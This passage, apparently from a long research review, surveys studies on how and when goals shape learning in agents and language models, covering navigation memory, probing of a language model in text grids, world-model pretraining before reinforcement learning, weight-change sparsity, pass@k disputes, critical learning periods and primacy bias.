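Another decoder estimated where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. It was less accurate for detours, which Wijmans and colleagues define as parts of a route that roughly form a loop. Of the 216 episodes they checked by hand, 62% contained a detour, and the average detour took 101 steps. They conclude that the agent's memory keeps what matters for reaching the target and loses the rest, and that this partly explains the shortcuts. But a second agent could also skip a dead end because the memory marks it as a dead end. The decoder's errors make forgetting the more likely explanation, though the memory could still hold enough information to avoid a room but too little to locate it.

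The main control was a network with the same architecture but random weights, which received the same observations along the same routes. The floor plan from its memory had only 12.5% overlap, and the memory helped the second agent no more than an empty one did. A useful map therefore requires training, but this control can't show whether the training had to involve a goal. A network trained to predict its own next movement would also benefit from knowing where the walls are, because a wall changes what a forward step does. Its memory might keep the detours for that reason, or might lose them too because 3,072 numbers can't hold everything.

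Two further results suggest that even when agents all had to reach a point, what they remembered also depended on what else they could rely on. Agents with the same architecture and reward, trained in a single house with fixed coordinates, memorized its shortest routes. They stopped following walls and never succeeded in a new house. In agents with a depth camera, the evidence for a map was mixed. An untrained network's memory gave slightly better overlap than a trained network's, but the trained network's memory did better on a measure that weights free and blocked space equally (61.8% compared with 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that sight allows an easier solution.

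The study also does not separate the effects of training from those of the current goal, because every agent was trained to reach targets and received the current target's coordinates at each step. A researcher could separate them by leading one trained agent along the same route several times with different targets. If the agent forgot the same detours each time, the forgetting would be learned in training, but if it remembered a side room whenever the target was near it, the current goal would be determining what it remembered.

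### What a goal allows an agent to forget

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose that an agent's goals determine what counts as a state. A hungry person sorts objects by whether they are edible, while a cold person sorts the same objects by whether they give heat. Most accounts of reinforcement learning instead treat the states as given, and the agent learns which of them are rewarding.

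The definition starts from an experience, a sequence of observations and actions h = o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ. A goal g is a preference between probability distributions over such experiences, and A ⪰_g B means that A is at least as desirable as B. If B is also at least as desirable as A, the two are equivalent, written A ~_g B. The states are then

S_g = Δ(H)/~_g

where Δ(H) is the set of all distributions over finite experiences, and the slash means sorting them into groups whose members are equally desirable.

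An agent's goal determines which experiences it treats as the same state. Suppose a garden yields two apples on the first morning, two apples and five logs on the second, and only five logs on the third. An agent that cares only about apples would treat the first two mornings as the same state, while one that cares only about logs would group the second and third.

Such states are a poor guide to what an agent should remember, because two experiences can be equally desirable so far but require different actions. An agent with two apples under a full tree should keep picking, while one with two apples in an empty field should move on. Amir and colleagues accept that their states discard information and may not support the best decisions. They illustrate the theory with rats choosing between two wells of sugar water, and infer each rat's goal by finding the preferences that best fit its choices.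 The example shows how to apply the definition but doesn't test whether goals shaped anything in the rats' brains.

*Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), a study of memory in software agents, instead defines what an agent needs to remember by what the rest of its task requires. At any point in a task, two histories are equivalent if the remaining steps require the same answers after both, and the agent can safely forget whatever distinguishes them. A blind agent can therefore forget a dead end that it will never need again, but it should remember the dead end if the next request might be for a key that lies there.

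An agent that may face a wider range of requests can forget less. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove that a memory with enough information to estimate values for related goals can be used to reconstruct approximately how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions. Richens and colleagues derived a similar result from an agent's choices rather than its memory. An agent prepared for many goals would then end up with a memory much like the one that model-first training aims for.

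### Obstacles that people notice

The clearest evidence that a goal can reorganise attention within seconds comes from people. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked participants to steer a dot through mazes on a screen. They proposed that a person planning a route represents only some of the obstacles, and that the best selection c maximises

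VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

VOR stands for the value of representation. The plan π_c is the best plan for a maze containing only the selected obstacles, and U(π_c) is that plan's score in the real maze, where each step subtracts one point. The last term, |c|, is the number of obstacles selected. An obstacle is therefore worth representing if planning without it would add more than one step.

In the first experiment, 161 people each completed twelve mazes with seven movable obstacles and then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The formula predicted their ratings. Ho and colleagues then designed mazes in which some obstacles lay far from the best route but determined which route was best. After each maze, they showed 78 participants two possible obstacles and asked which one had been there. Participants were more accurate about the obstacles that the formula selected.

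People might also remember an obstacle because they looked at it or moved past it, so two more groups saw the same mazes without having to plan. One group viewed them as patterns during an unrelated task, and the other followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. The formula still helped predict the planners' memories after the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered. In another version, obstacles stayed hidden until participants moved the mouse over them, and people tended to uncover the ones the formula scored higher.

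The start, the goal and the movable obstacles changed on every trial, so participants could not have learned beforehand which obstacles would matter. They must have made the selection while planning. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) applies the same idea to driving, where someone overtaking a car also has to represent the traffic in the passing lane.

These experiments can't show whether a mind could learn to select in this way without early goals, since every participant had pursued goals all their life. How people find a good selection is also unclear. The model plans with each of the 128 subsets of seven obstacles and compares the results, which is far more work than planning once with all seven. Ho and colleagues say this search isn't meant to describe the mental process, and they leave open how people acquire the skill, as LeCun did for the configurator.

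### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar reorganisation inside a network. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, a grid written as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the agent and the goal. The model had to reach the goal one move at a time, writing out its reasoning before each move. They used probes to read its activations just before and just after the reasoning.

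Before the network began reasoning, a probe with a hidden layer correctly identified about 70% of the squares in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. A linear probe identified only 20% to 39%, so the network does not encode the map in a simple form. Part of the 70% is easy to get, because the outer squares are always walls and the probe also receives each square's coordinates. The positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence of a map, since they vary. The probe usually found them but gave the same labels to several neighbouring squares, so the map shows their positions only roughly.

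After reasoning, the map was harder to recover and the next move was easier.

| What the probe recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of all squares | 75% | 60% |
| The agent's square | 85% | 55% |
| The goal's square | 83% | 56% |
| The next action | 40.3% | 53.9% |
| The next four actions, all correct | 13% | 9% |

Random guessing would get the next action right 25% of the time and all of the next four right about 0.4% of the time. Arghal and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from the general layout towards what the next move requires. Even the goal's location became harder to read, presumably because the model needs that location to choose a move but not to carry the move out.

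All of this happened within one episode, long after training had finished, and no weights changed between the two measurements. A system can therefore change what it represents while pursuing a goal it received only in its instructions, without having trained on that goal from the start. Its earlier training may still have taught it how to do this.

The evidence that the goal itself caused the change is weaker. In the probing tests, every grid came with the same instruction to reach the goal, so the probes compare two stages of one task rather than two goals. Asking the model to count the walls of the same grid would be a useful control. The probes also read only three positions in the text at each stage. A detail missing from those positions isn't necessarily lost, because the network could still attend to the grid or to its own written reasoning. Arghal and colleagues did not alter the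 activations to see whether the model's moves would change.

In one behavioural test, Arghal and colleagues placed a key in some grids that had no door for it to open. The model made few mistakes, but 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with goals, because keys are worth collecting in many games. If so, an association stored in the model's weights from old goals was still affecting its behaviour under a new one.

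### Keeping the past for a later goal

In experiments from 1929 onwards, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they ran straight to the right place. Psychologists call this latent learning. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that neural networks mostly lack it, because training stores what the current task needs in the weights and leaves out much of what other tasks could use.

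Their simplest example is a language model trained on the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". The model can learn to answer who Plato taught and still fail when asked who taught Aristotle. If the sentence is in its context (the text it is currently processing), it answers both questions easily. Similarly, an agent in a maze may pass an object on its way to another target. Training may change the agent's weights only in ways that help it reach the target, even though the record of its walk also shows where the object is.

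This comparison nearly separates the two effects of a goal. In both cases the model has had the same experience and already knows how to perform the second task, but the experience is either stored only in the weights or available in its original form when the model is given the new goal. Lampinen and colleagues gave models a retrieval system that brought relevant past episodes back into context, and the models then did better on many of the tests they had failed. The retrieval system was an oracle that always selected the relevant episodes. The result shows that a model can use an old episode for a new goal if the episode has been stored and can be retrieved.

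In *ReuseMem*, Kang, Jung and colleagues (2026) also trained the retrieval step. Their robot watches a scene and stores visual features without knowing what it will be asked to do. For example, it might see a USB drive go into one of two cases before someone closes and moves them. One later request could be to fetch the case with the drive, and another could be to return that case to its original place. For each request, a module called the Reader selects 24 past observations, and the robot's policy combines them with its current view.

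The main test used 200 simulated recordings with two possible requests each. When the robot chose what to recall according to the goal, it completed both requests for 60.5% of the recordings. With 24 evenly spaced observations, the same stored memory and an equivalently trained policy, it did so for 36.0%, and without any memory for 5.5%. Goal-based recall therefore made a large difference even though the goal had no influence on what was stored. It worked least well when hidden objects changed places, with the robot completing both requests for only 30% of those recordings.

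The Reader did need goals during training, because it learned by comparing selections of past observations by how well each helped predict an expert's actions for a given request. So the robot could record observations before it had a goal, but it needed goals to learn how to search them. The experiment didn't test a memory recorded with the request already known, which would show whether receiving the request late hurt performance.

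A goal that at first acts only when it is used can also become learned. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) describes experiments in which people at first learned less efficiently from images they had been told to treat as goals than from ordinary rewards. The difference eventually almost disappeared when the goal images stayed the same across blocks of trials. The paper attributes this to a transfer from working memory to longer-term storage, which it infers from how well people learned.

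## Language models given a goal after pretraining

Language models are the largest trial so far of adding goals late. Engineers first train a transformer to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. They then fine-tune it on examples of requests and good answers, a step called instruction tuning. Next, they train it by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on human preferences or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, on automatic checks of the answer. Researchers call training with automatic checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Engineers usually let the weights change throughout, so a late goal can in principle alter anything the model learned from text.

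But the trial included no matching models trained with the goal from the start, so its success doesn't show that adding a goal later works as well.

### Text, worlds and order

Sutton's objection that predicting text is not modelling the world is about what a model learns from, not when it receives a goal. A network rewarded for its writing from the start of training might still be poor at predicting what happens when someone pushes a block. DINO-WM learned from images and actions, which largely meets the objection, yet it received its goal only after its world model was trained.

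Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, make a narrower version of Sutton's point, that next-token training teaches a model how text continues but doesn't directly train it to predict the results of actions. The model may still learn to predict them indirectly, since recipes, game records and repair manuals are full of actions and their results. For instance, a transformer trained only on transcripts of Othello moves learned to represent the position on the board, which the transcripts never show.

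### Predicting a Rubik's Cube before solving it

Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, cite the Othello result and test whether a better representation of the state helps once reinforcement learning begins. They train small transformers from scratch to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's Cubes. The input lists the colour of every square on a scrambled cube, and the network has to write out moves that solve it. It never receives the colours again, so it has to keep track of them internally.

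Gupta and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- In ordinary fine-tuning, the network learns to copy optimal solutions.
- In pretraining followed by fine-tuning, it first learns to predict the colour of every square after each of a series of random moves, then learns to copy solutions.
- In joint training, it learns to copy solutions and predict the colours along the way at the same time.

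They followed each of these with a reinforcement learning method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO has the network attempt the same problem several times (eight here) and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The reward was 1 for solving the cube and 0 otherwise. To check that any improvement came from GRPO rather than from extra data, Gupta and colleagues split the training cubes in half. Some networks trained on only the first half, some continued their original training on the second half, and some switched to GRPO for the second half. The table gives the share of 3×3×3 test cubes solved, averaged over five runs.

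| Training | First half | Both halves | First half, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying solutions | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Predicting colours, then copying | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| Both together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

Learning to predict colours improved performance before GRPO and also increased the gain from GRPO. GRPO added 2.2 percentage points for networks that had only copied solutions, 4.4 for the pretrained networks and 3.9 for the jointly trained ones.

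Linear probes confirmed that pretraining had improved the representation. Without pretraining, probes of the 2×2×2 networks correctly identified the colours of 39% of the squares, compared with about 17% for guessing among six colours. After five passes through an eighth of the available pretraining data, they identified 75%. For the larger cube, accuracy was already 56% without pretraining and also rose with it.

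The networks also used this information. Gupta and colleagues edited the activations so that the probes would read a different cube, then checked whether the network's next move suited the new cube. This worked more often in networks that had trained on colours.

To see how the representation related to later gains, they varied only the amount of pretraining, which produced 41 networks for each size of cube. On the smaller cube, the correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from GRPO was 0.80. On the larger one it was only 0.35, although it rose to 0.84 when they left out the seven networks with the lowest probe accuracy. The larger cube also had less variation in the gains to explain, with averages ranging only from 4.7 to 6.0 points across groups of networks sorted by probe accuracy.

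Results on the smaller cube show one way pretraining can help. Without it, the network solved 0.01% of cubes both before and after GRPO, while the most heavily pretrained network improved from 12.9% to 37.7%. If every attempt had a 0.01% chance of success, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight attempts would contain a success for GRPO to reinforce. With a 12.9% chance, about two-thirds of the groups would. A better world model may therefore help mainly by producing enough early successes, as Patel argued for language models. Testing whether it also makes each success more useful would require comparing networks that solve equally many cubes but differ in probe accuracy.

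In another experiment, pretraining helped even though a fixed number of examples had to be split between predicting colours and copying solutions. With five passes through the data, the networks did best on both sizes of cube when an eighth of the examples were used for predicting colours. With a larger share, the harm from having fewer solutions to copy outweighed the benefit of a better representation.

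This comparison comes close to testing the order claim, because joint training included the goal from the start, while the pretrained networks were given it afterwards. After GRPO, joint training was 1.6 points ahead on the larger cube, but pretraining was ahead on the smaller one, with the shortest possible solution in 18.8% of cases, compared with 10.4% for joint training. Pretraining also used extra sequences of random moves, so the two strategies differed in their data as well as their order. The experiment did not include networks that learned to copy solutions first and predict colours afterwards.

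### Training on the wrong predictions

The cube networks were trained from scratch. Che and colleagues instead started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model that was already pretrained and instruction-tuned, and trained it to predict what would happen in two text environments. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks such as heating an apple, and in ScienceWorld, it solves scientific problems.

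During this training, the model reads what has happened so far and an action, then writes a prediction of the next observation. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to a target, and GRPO adjusts the weights. The model gets no reward for completing a task. Other researchers had found that such training makes agents more successful, and the natural explanation is that better predictions help them choose better actions.

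Che and colleagues tested that explanation with two controls. In the first, the target was a real observation from a different situation in the same environment. For example, if the action was to open the microwave, the target might describe a drawer. In the second, a coin flip decided the reward. The table shows the results in ALFWorld when the agent received a list of permitted actions.

| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts | Steps with no executed action |
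|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 63.3% |
| Match with the true observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 19.4% |
| Match with a wrong observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 19.5% |

The agent's success more than tripled between the first two rows, but most of that gain must come from something the forms of training share rather than from better prediction. Training on wrong observations made the predictions much worse and still produced 89% of the improvement in single attempts, and the coin flip produced 73%. Training on true observations raised success by only 2.8 points more than training on wrong ones.

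Much of the gain seems to have come from fewer failed actions, shown in the last column. Before the extra training, the agent failed to carry out any action on nearly two-thirds of its steps, for example because it wrote the command incorrectly or tried something impossible. All three forms of training brought this below 20%. The trained agents also repeated themselves less and compared possible actions more often. The experiments don't explain how training with a coin flip could cause these changes, since on average a coin flip favours no answer over any other.

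Consistent scoring also helped, even when the targets were wrong. When Che and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the model's attempts at the same prediction, success in single attempts fell from 37.3% to 28.4% with true targets and from 34.6% to 31.7% with wrong ones. Without the list of permitted actions, the agents trained on wrong observations even did better than those trained on true ones (14.5% compared with 9.0%).

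These results weaken the case that better prediction leads to better action, but they don't prove that a world model is useless to an agent. Che and colleagues measured the predictions the model wrote, not what its activations encoded. After training on wrong targets, the model may still have represented what opening a microwave does and used this to choose actions, even though it had learned to write wrong predictions.

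The results may also differ from those of the cube study because the models started with different knowledge. Qwen2.5 already predicted almost half the household observations correctly, so it may have had most of the knowledge it needed. The cube networks had to learn everything about the cube from their training, and editing their activations changed their moves. Still, the cube study would be stronger with a control like Che and colleagues', such as pretraining on colours from the wrong cube. This would separate the benefit of learning how a cube turns from that of any early practice with similar sequences.

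### How many weights reinforcement learning changes

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. If adding a goal late required thoroughly reorganising the model, one might expect reinforcement learning to change most of the weights.

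They then repeated the reinforcement learning but allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the first run and did at least as well on the tests, so the other weights evidently hadn't needed to change. On one set of mathematics problems, the restricted model scored 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for the model from the first run.

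How many weights change seems to depend more on the source of the training text than on the use of rewards. A model needs less adjustment to make its own answers more likely than to imitate someone else's. Supervised fine-tuning also left 91.2% of the weights unchanged when the examples were correct answers that the model itself had written. Mukherjee and colleagues found that only 6.8% stayed the same under a preference-based method trained on text unlike the model's own.

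Rounding accounts for part of the pattern. Engineers usually store the weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at every step, but a typical learning rate is around 0.000003, and rounding the weight erases a step of that size. If the training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, ten or eleven such steps in the same direction would change the stored value.

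*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a test designed for bfloat16 instead of Mukherjee and colleagues' fixed tolerance of 0.00001. With that tolerance, a weight of 0.0001 could change by 8% and still count as unchanged. By the new test, 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The difference between the two methods remains, but the changes are more widespread than the earlier figures suggested. They also spread with longer training. Two models trained for an unusually long time had only 36% and 38% of their weights unchanged, compared with 46% to 54% for three shorter runs from the same starting model.

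Zhu and colleagues found that different runs tend to change the same weights, even when the runs use different data and algorithms. Rounding can't explain this overlap, which they attribute to the structure that pretraining leaves behind. If so, pretraining influences where a later goal can most easily take effect.

### Why small changes can matter

The share of weights that change is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of 4,000 inputs, all equal to 1 or −1, by a weight and adds up the results. If every weight moves by 0.0005 in the direction that raises the total, the unit's output rises by 2. Although each weight has changed only slightly, the unit might now activate when it previously did not.

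Long answers can magnify small changes further. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. If any mistake ruins the answer, the model succeeds about 13% of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.5% raises the success rate to about 61%.

Engineers can also change almost every weight in a layer without affecting the model's outputs, by reordering the layer's units and rearranging their connections to match. Counting how many weights changed therefore can't show whether a goal added after pretraining changed the model deeply or superficially, so researchers have to look at the activations or at what the model can do.

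The size of an effect also depends on where in the network the changes occur. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning concentrates its changes on a few neurons and makes them activate strongly. A small set of weights can have a large influence if those weights connect to the inputs of such neurons.

### Changes in internal features

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked the activations of a small language model through 13 stages of GRPO training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation vector down into features, most of them zero. Ideally, each feature has a recognisable meaning. They used the same autoencoder at every stage, so they could follow the same features over time.

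The changes were small, gradual and strongest near the output. Features linked to arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and the start of a new step became more active, while those linked to the people, objects and units in a problem became less active.

When Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the original model's activations, without changing any weights, the share of answers that were both correct and correctly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%. Reinforcement learning had raised it to 17.5%. Most of this improvement was in formatting, because the original model could often find the answer but failed to put it where the grading program looked. The difference in accuracy was much smaller when formatting didn't count.

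Over another 2,000 training steps, the share of correct answers, regardless of format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Formatting had changed mostly in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved gradually. Researchers who stop training early could therefore wrongly conclude that reinforcement learning can change only formatting.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of each model on the same problems, one by reinforcement learning and one by supervised fine-tuning. They then described the activations of all the models with a shared list of features. Supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed fewer features and largely preserved the original ones.

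One of the original models scored 77.6% on a test of everyday common sense. After training on mathematics, the version trained by reinforcement learning scored 76.1% and the supervised version scored 30.1%. Adding a goal after pretraining can therefore leave earlier knowledge mostly intact or damage it badly, depending on how engineers add it. The supervised version learned from solutions written by a teacher model, so the unfamiliar text may have caused more of the damage than the lack of a reward.

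Shi and colleagues also found a small group of features that were more active when reinforcement learning had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Switching these features off made the trained model worse on many kinds of task, and strengthening them in the original model made it better. Because strengthening them helped, the original model must already have had some form of these features. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly improves how a model uses what it learned in pretraining.

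Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, reached a similar conclusion by planting mistakes in solutions to school mathematics problems. They trained probes to detect the mistakes from the activations of a model with about a billion parameters. The probes' scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 through 13 stages of reinforcement learning, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Activations changed clearly at the final answer but hardly at all during the reasoning. However, the model improved only from 58.0% to 61.3% over those stages, so there was little new ability for the probes to detect.

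### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

A base model, the model before reinforcement learning, may be able to solve a problem but seldom do so on the first try. Researchers look for such hidden abilities with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If they make n attempts and c of them succeed, they estimate it as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20%. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of these contain no success, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

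The measure became central to a dispute in 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by RLVR. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR had made some existing solutions more likely rather than adding new abilities.

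This reversal can occur with just two problems. Suppose a base model solves the first problem half the time and the second 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 has risen from 26% to 47.5%. With 64 attempts, the base model almost always solves the first problem and has a 73% chance of solving the second. Its average pass@64 is therefore about 86%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

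Du and colleagues found direct evidence that reinforcement learning selects among answers the base model can already produce. They examined 29 school mathematics problems for which training had changed the model's preferred answer from wrong to right. When the base model made repeated random attempts at these problems, its pass@k, the rate at which at least one of k attempts is correct, rose from 23.5% with one attempt to 78% with eight and 100% with 64. The base model could therefore solve all of these problems before reinforcement learning. It was already fairly capable at school mathematics, though, so harder problems might give a different result.

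Liu and colleagues responded to the selection account in 2025 by training a model for much longer and on a wider range of problems. They reported that the trained model still outperformed the base model at large k. This result is consistent with the slow improvement in reasoning that Du and colleagues found, and suggests that some of the early disagreement came from differences in training length.

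*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve some that the base model could. Average pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems. When the training updates came only from the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

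Even 256 failed attempts don't prove that a base model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Reinforcement learning could make such a rare solution common, which would look like a new ability. A base model can also appear to have an ability it lacks. If it has a 1% chance of guessing the right answer without sound reasoning, it will probably do so at least once in 256 attempts.

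Some more recent results don't show the reversal that Yue and colleagues found. In Bangera and Gupta's experiment, pass@1 and pass@256 both rose, the latter from 94.5% to 96.9%. But a higher pass@k doesn't prove the reward taught the model anything about the task, since the coin-flip reward raised pass@64 in ALFWorld from 56.2% to 87.2%. The ALFWorld agent had often failed to act at all, and after training it could try actions that might work.

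The sharp distinction between adding abilities and selecting existing ones therefore seems artificial. A language model gives almost every possible answer some probability, and reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. A solution that used to appear once in 1,000 tries and now appears half the time is effectively new to someone who can make only one attempt. The distinction still matters for the repair claim, because making a rare solution common may require far less training than teaching the model something it did not learn in pretraining.

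Losing solutions that the base model could find can also make a model less useful. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects problems the base model solves only occasionally, and found that most of the method's advantage came from keeping those problems solvable. The experiments covered one family of models and two mathematics tests. Extra attempts help most on problems that a model solves only occasionally, so a model that can no longer solve them may do better in a single attempt but be less useful to a system that searches through many answers. It may also be a worse starting point for a later goal that depends on those solutions.

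## Experiments that change when the goal arrives

The effect of a goal's timing is hard to test because introducing a training signal earlier usually also gives the network more of it. Several experiments on image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models have deliberately varied the timing, but most also changed something else.

### Networks that first saw blurred images

Park compared the early settling of his map of cities to critical learning periods, when a temporary problem can do lasting harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) took the idea from eyesight in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*. A child whose cataract goes untreated for too long may never see well with that eye, even after surgery.

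Researchers trained a network to recognise objects in photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. At first they blurred each photograph by shrinking it to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on clear photographs for 160 epochs, or passes through the data, the same number as a control network that saw only clear ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate could be three times the control's.

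In another test, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different points. It did the most harm around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or no harm later. Since the amount of blur was the same each time, this is good evidence that timing can matter.

The falling learning rate does not fully explain the result. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and it fell by 3% per epoch. After 100 epochs the steps were about a twentieth of their original size, which might have kept a network that first saw clear images then from changing enough. But the critical period also appeared when Achille and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, although it lasted longer.

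Their own explanation uses the Fisher information of the weights w, which they summarise as

tr(F) = E‖∇_w ln p_w(y|x)‖²

where x is an image and y is a label drawn from the network's own predictions. The value is large when small changes to the weights would strongly alter those predictions. It rose steeply early in training and then fell, and the network's sensitivity to blur followed nearly the same curve.

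Measurements of each layer suggest what went wrong. A network trained on clear images relied mostly on its middle layers. One that saw blurred images until epoch 100 relied more on its higher layers, which process the overall structure of an image, and kept doing so after the images became clear. When the blur ended sooner, the network partly reorganised. Achille and colleagues conclude that networks form strong connections early and then lose the ability to redistribute them. The match between the two curves supports this but doesn't prove that falling Fisher information causes the loss.

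The networks trained on blurred images lacked visual detail, but they had the objective of naming the object from the first step. A JEPA that learns from sharp video has the detail but not that objective. Networks that first trained on upside-down images or with swapped labels recovered fully. Swapping labels comes closest to changing the goal, but if every cat is labelled "truck", the network still has to tell cats from everything else. A harder test would first train the network to sort photographs by background colour and only later to identify the objects.

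Early training on random noise did less lasting harm than early training on blurred images. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred images that there is no fine detail to detect. By this reasoning, early training does the most damage when the network learns to ignore something it will need later, which could happen with or without a goal.

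### Agents that learn too much from early rewards

In reinforcement learning, training toward a goal early can impair later learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using the standard soft actor-critic algorithm. One version of the agent collected 100 steps of experience, trained on them 100,000 times, and then continued normally. After almost a million more steps, it still had not recovered. They call this tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias.

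An agent that acts badly also collects poor data, so one experiment tested whether the data had caused an agent's failure. The agent had failed because it made nine updates per step. An untrained agent with the same settings, given the failed agent's recordings, improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The recordings therefore contained enough information, and the old agent's weights were preventing it from learning.

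The remedy was to periodically reset some or all of the layers to new random weights while keeping the recordings. The table shows average scores over the middle half of the results. Atari scores are on a different scale from the control task scores.

| Agent and input | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, Atari images | Last of five | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| DrQ, images of control tasks | Last three of seven | 569 | 762 |
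| SAC, measurements of the body | All | 501 | 656 |

These results are some evidence against the view that a goal should shape learning from the start. An agent bases its first estimates of value on very few rewards, and a network trained heavily on those estimates may learn features that fit a few early events. In a task with sparse rewards, one DrQ agent reached the goal in about 2% of its recorded attempts but learned nothing from them. With resets, DrQ learned a nearly optimal policy.

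But the experiments don't show that early rewards had spoiled the encoder. SPR, the Atari agent, did best when Nikishin and colleagues reset only its last layer, so the features below that layer were evidently still useful. SPR also trains its encoder to predict future latents, which may have protected it. In DrQ, resetting three layers worked slightly better than resetting one, so some of the harm there may be below the last layer. Probing the encoder before and after a reset would help locate it.

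The agents with and without resets had the same reward and took the same number of steps in the environment, but they behaved differently and so collected different data. All of them had the goal from the beginning. The heavily trained robot shows that too much early training on too little data can do lasting harm, but the harm might not depend on reward. A researcher could test this by using the same 100 steps and 100,000 updates to train the network only to predict the next observation, then introducing the reward.

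Researchers now usually treat the primacy bias as part of a wider problem, the loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised network. According to *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, recent work has shifted from early overfitting as the explanation to measurable changes in the network, such as units that stop responding, weights that grow too large and features that become redundant.

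In a theoretical analysis, *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) finds that changing data and targets shrink an agent's gradients and reduce the number of independent ways training can adjust its network's outputs. The data change as the agent improves and visits new situations, and the targets change because they include the agent's own forecasts of value. Learning a world model first would delay the moving value targets but wouldn't remove the problem completely, since a JEPA's targets come from an encoder that is itself changing, and an exploring agent's data change too.

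Early training appears especially risky. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC agents on three control tasks with different amounts of noise in the observations and actions, and found that plasticity fell most in the early stages. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. In the most difficult settings, however, unstable value learning did more damage than the gradual loss of plasticity, so an early goal could fail for either reason.

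### Human preferences from the first token

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because engineers can control which text a model reads and when. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared models that learned about human preferences throughout pretraining with models that learned about them only at the end. The preferences were to avoid offensive text, avoid revealing personal information, and write Python code in a standard style. An automatic scorer stood in for human judges.

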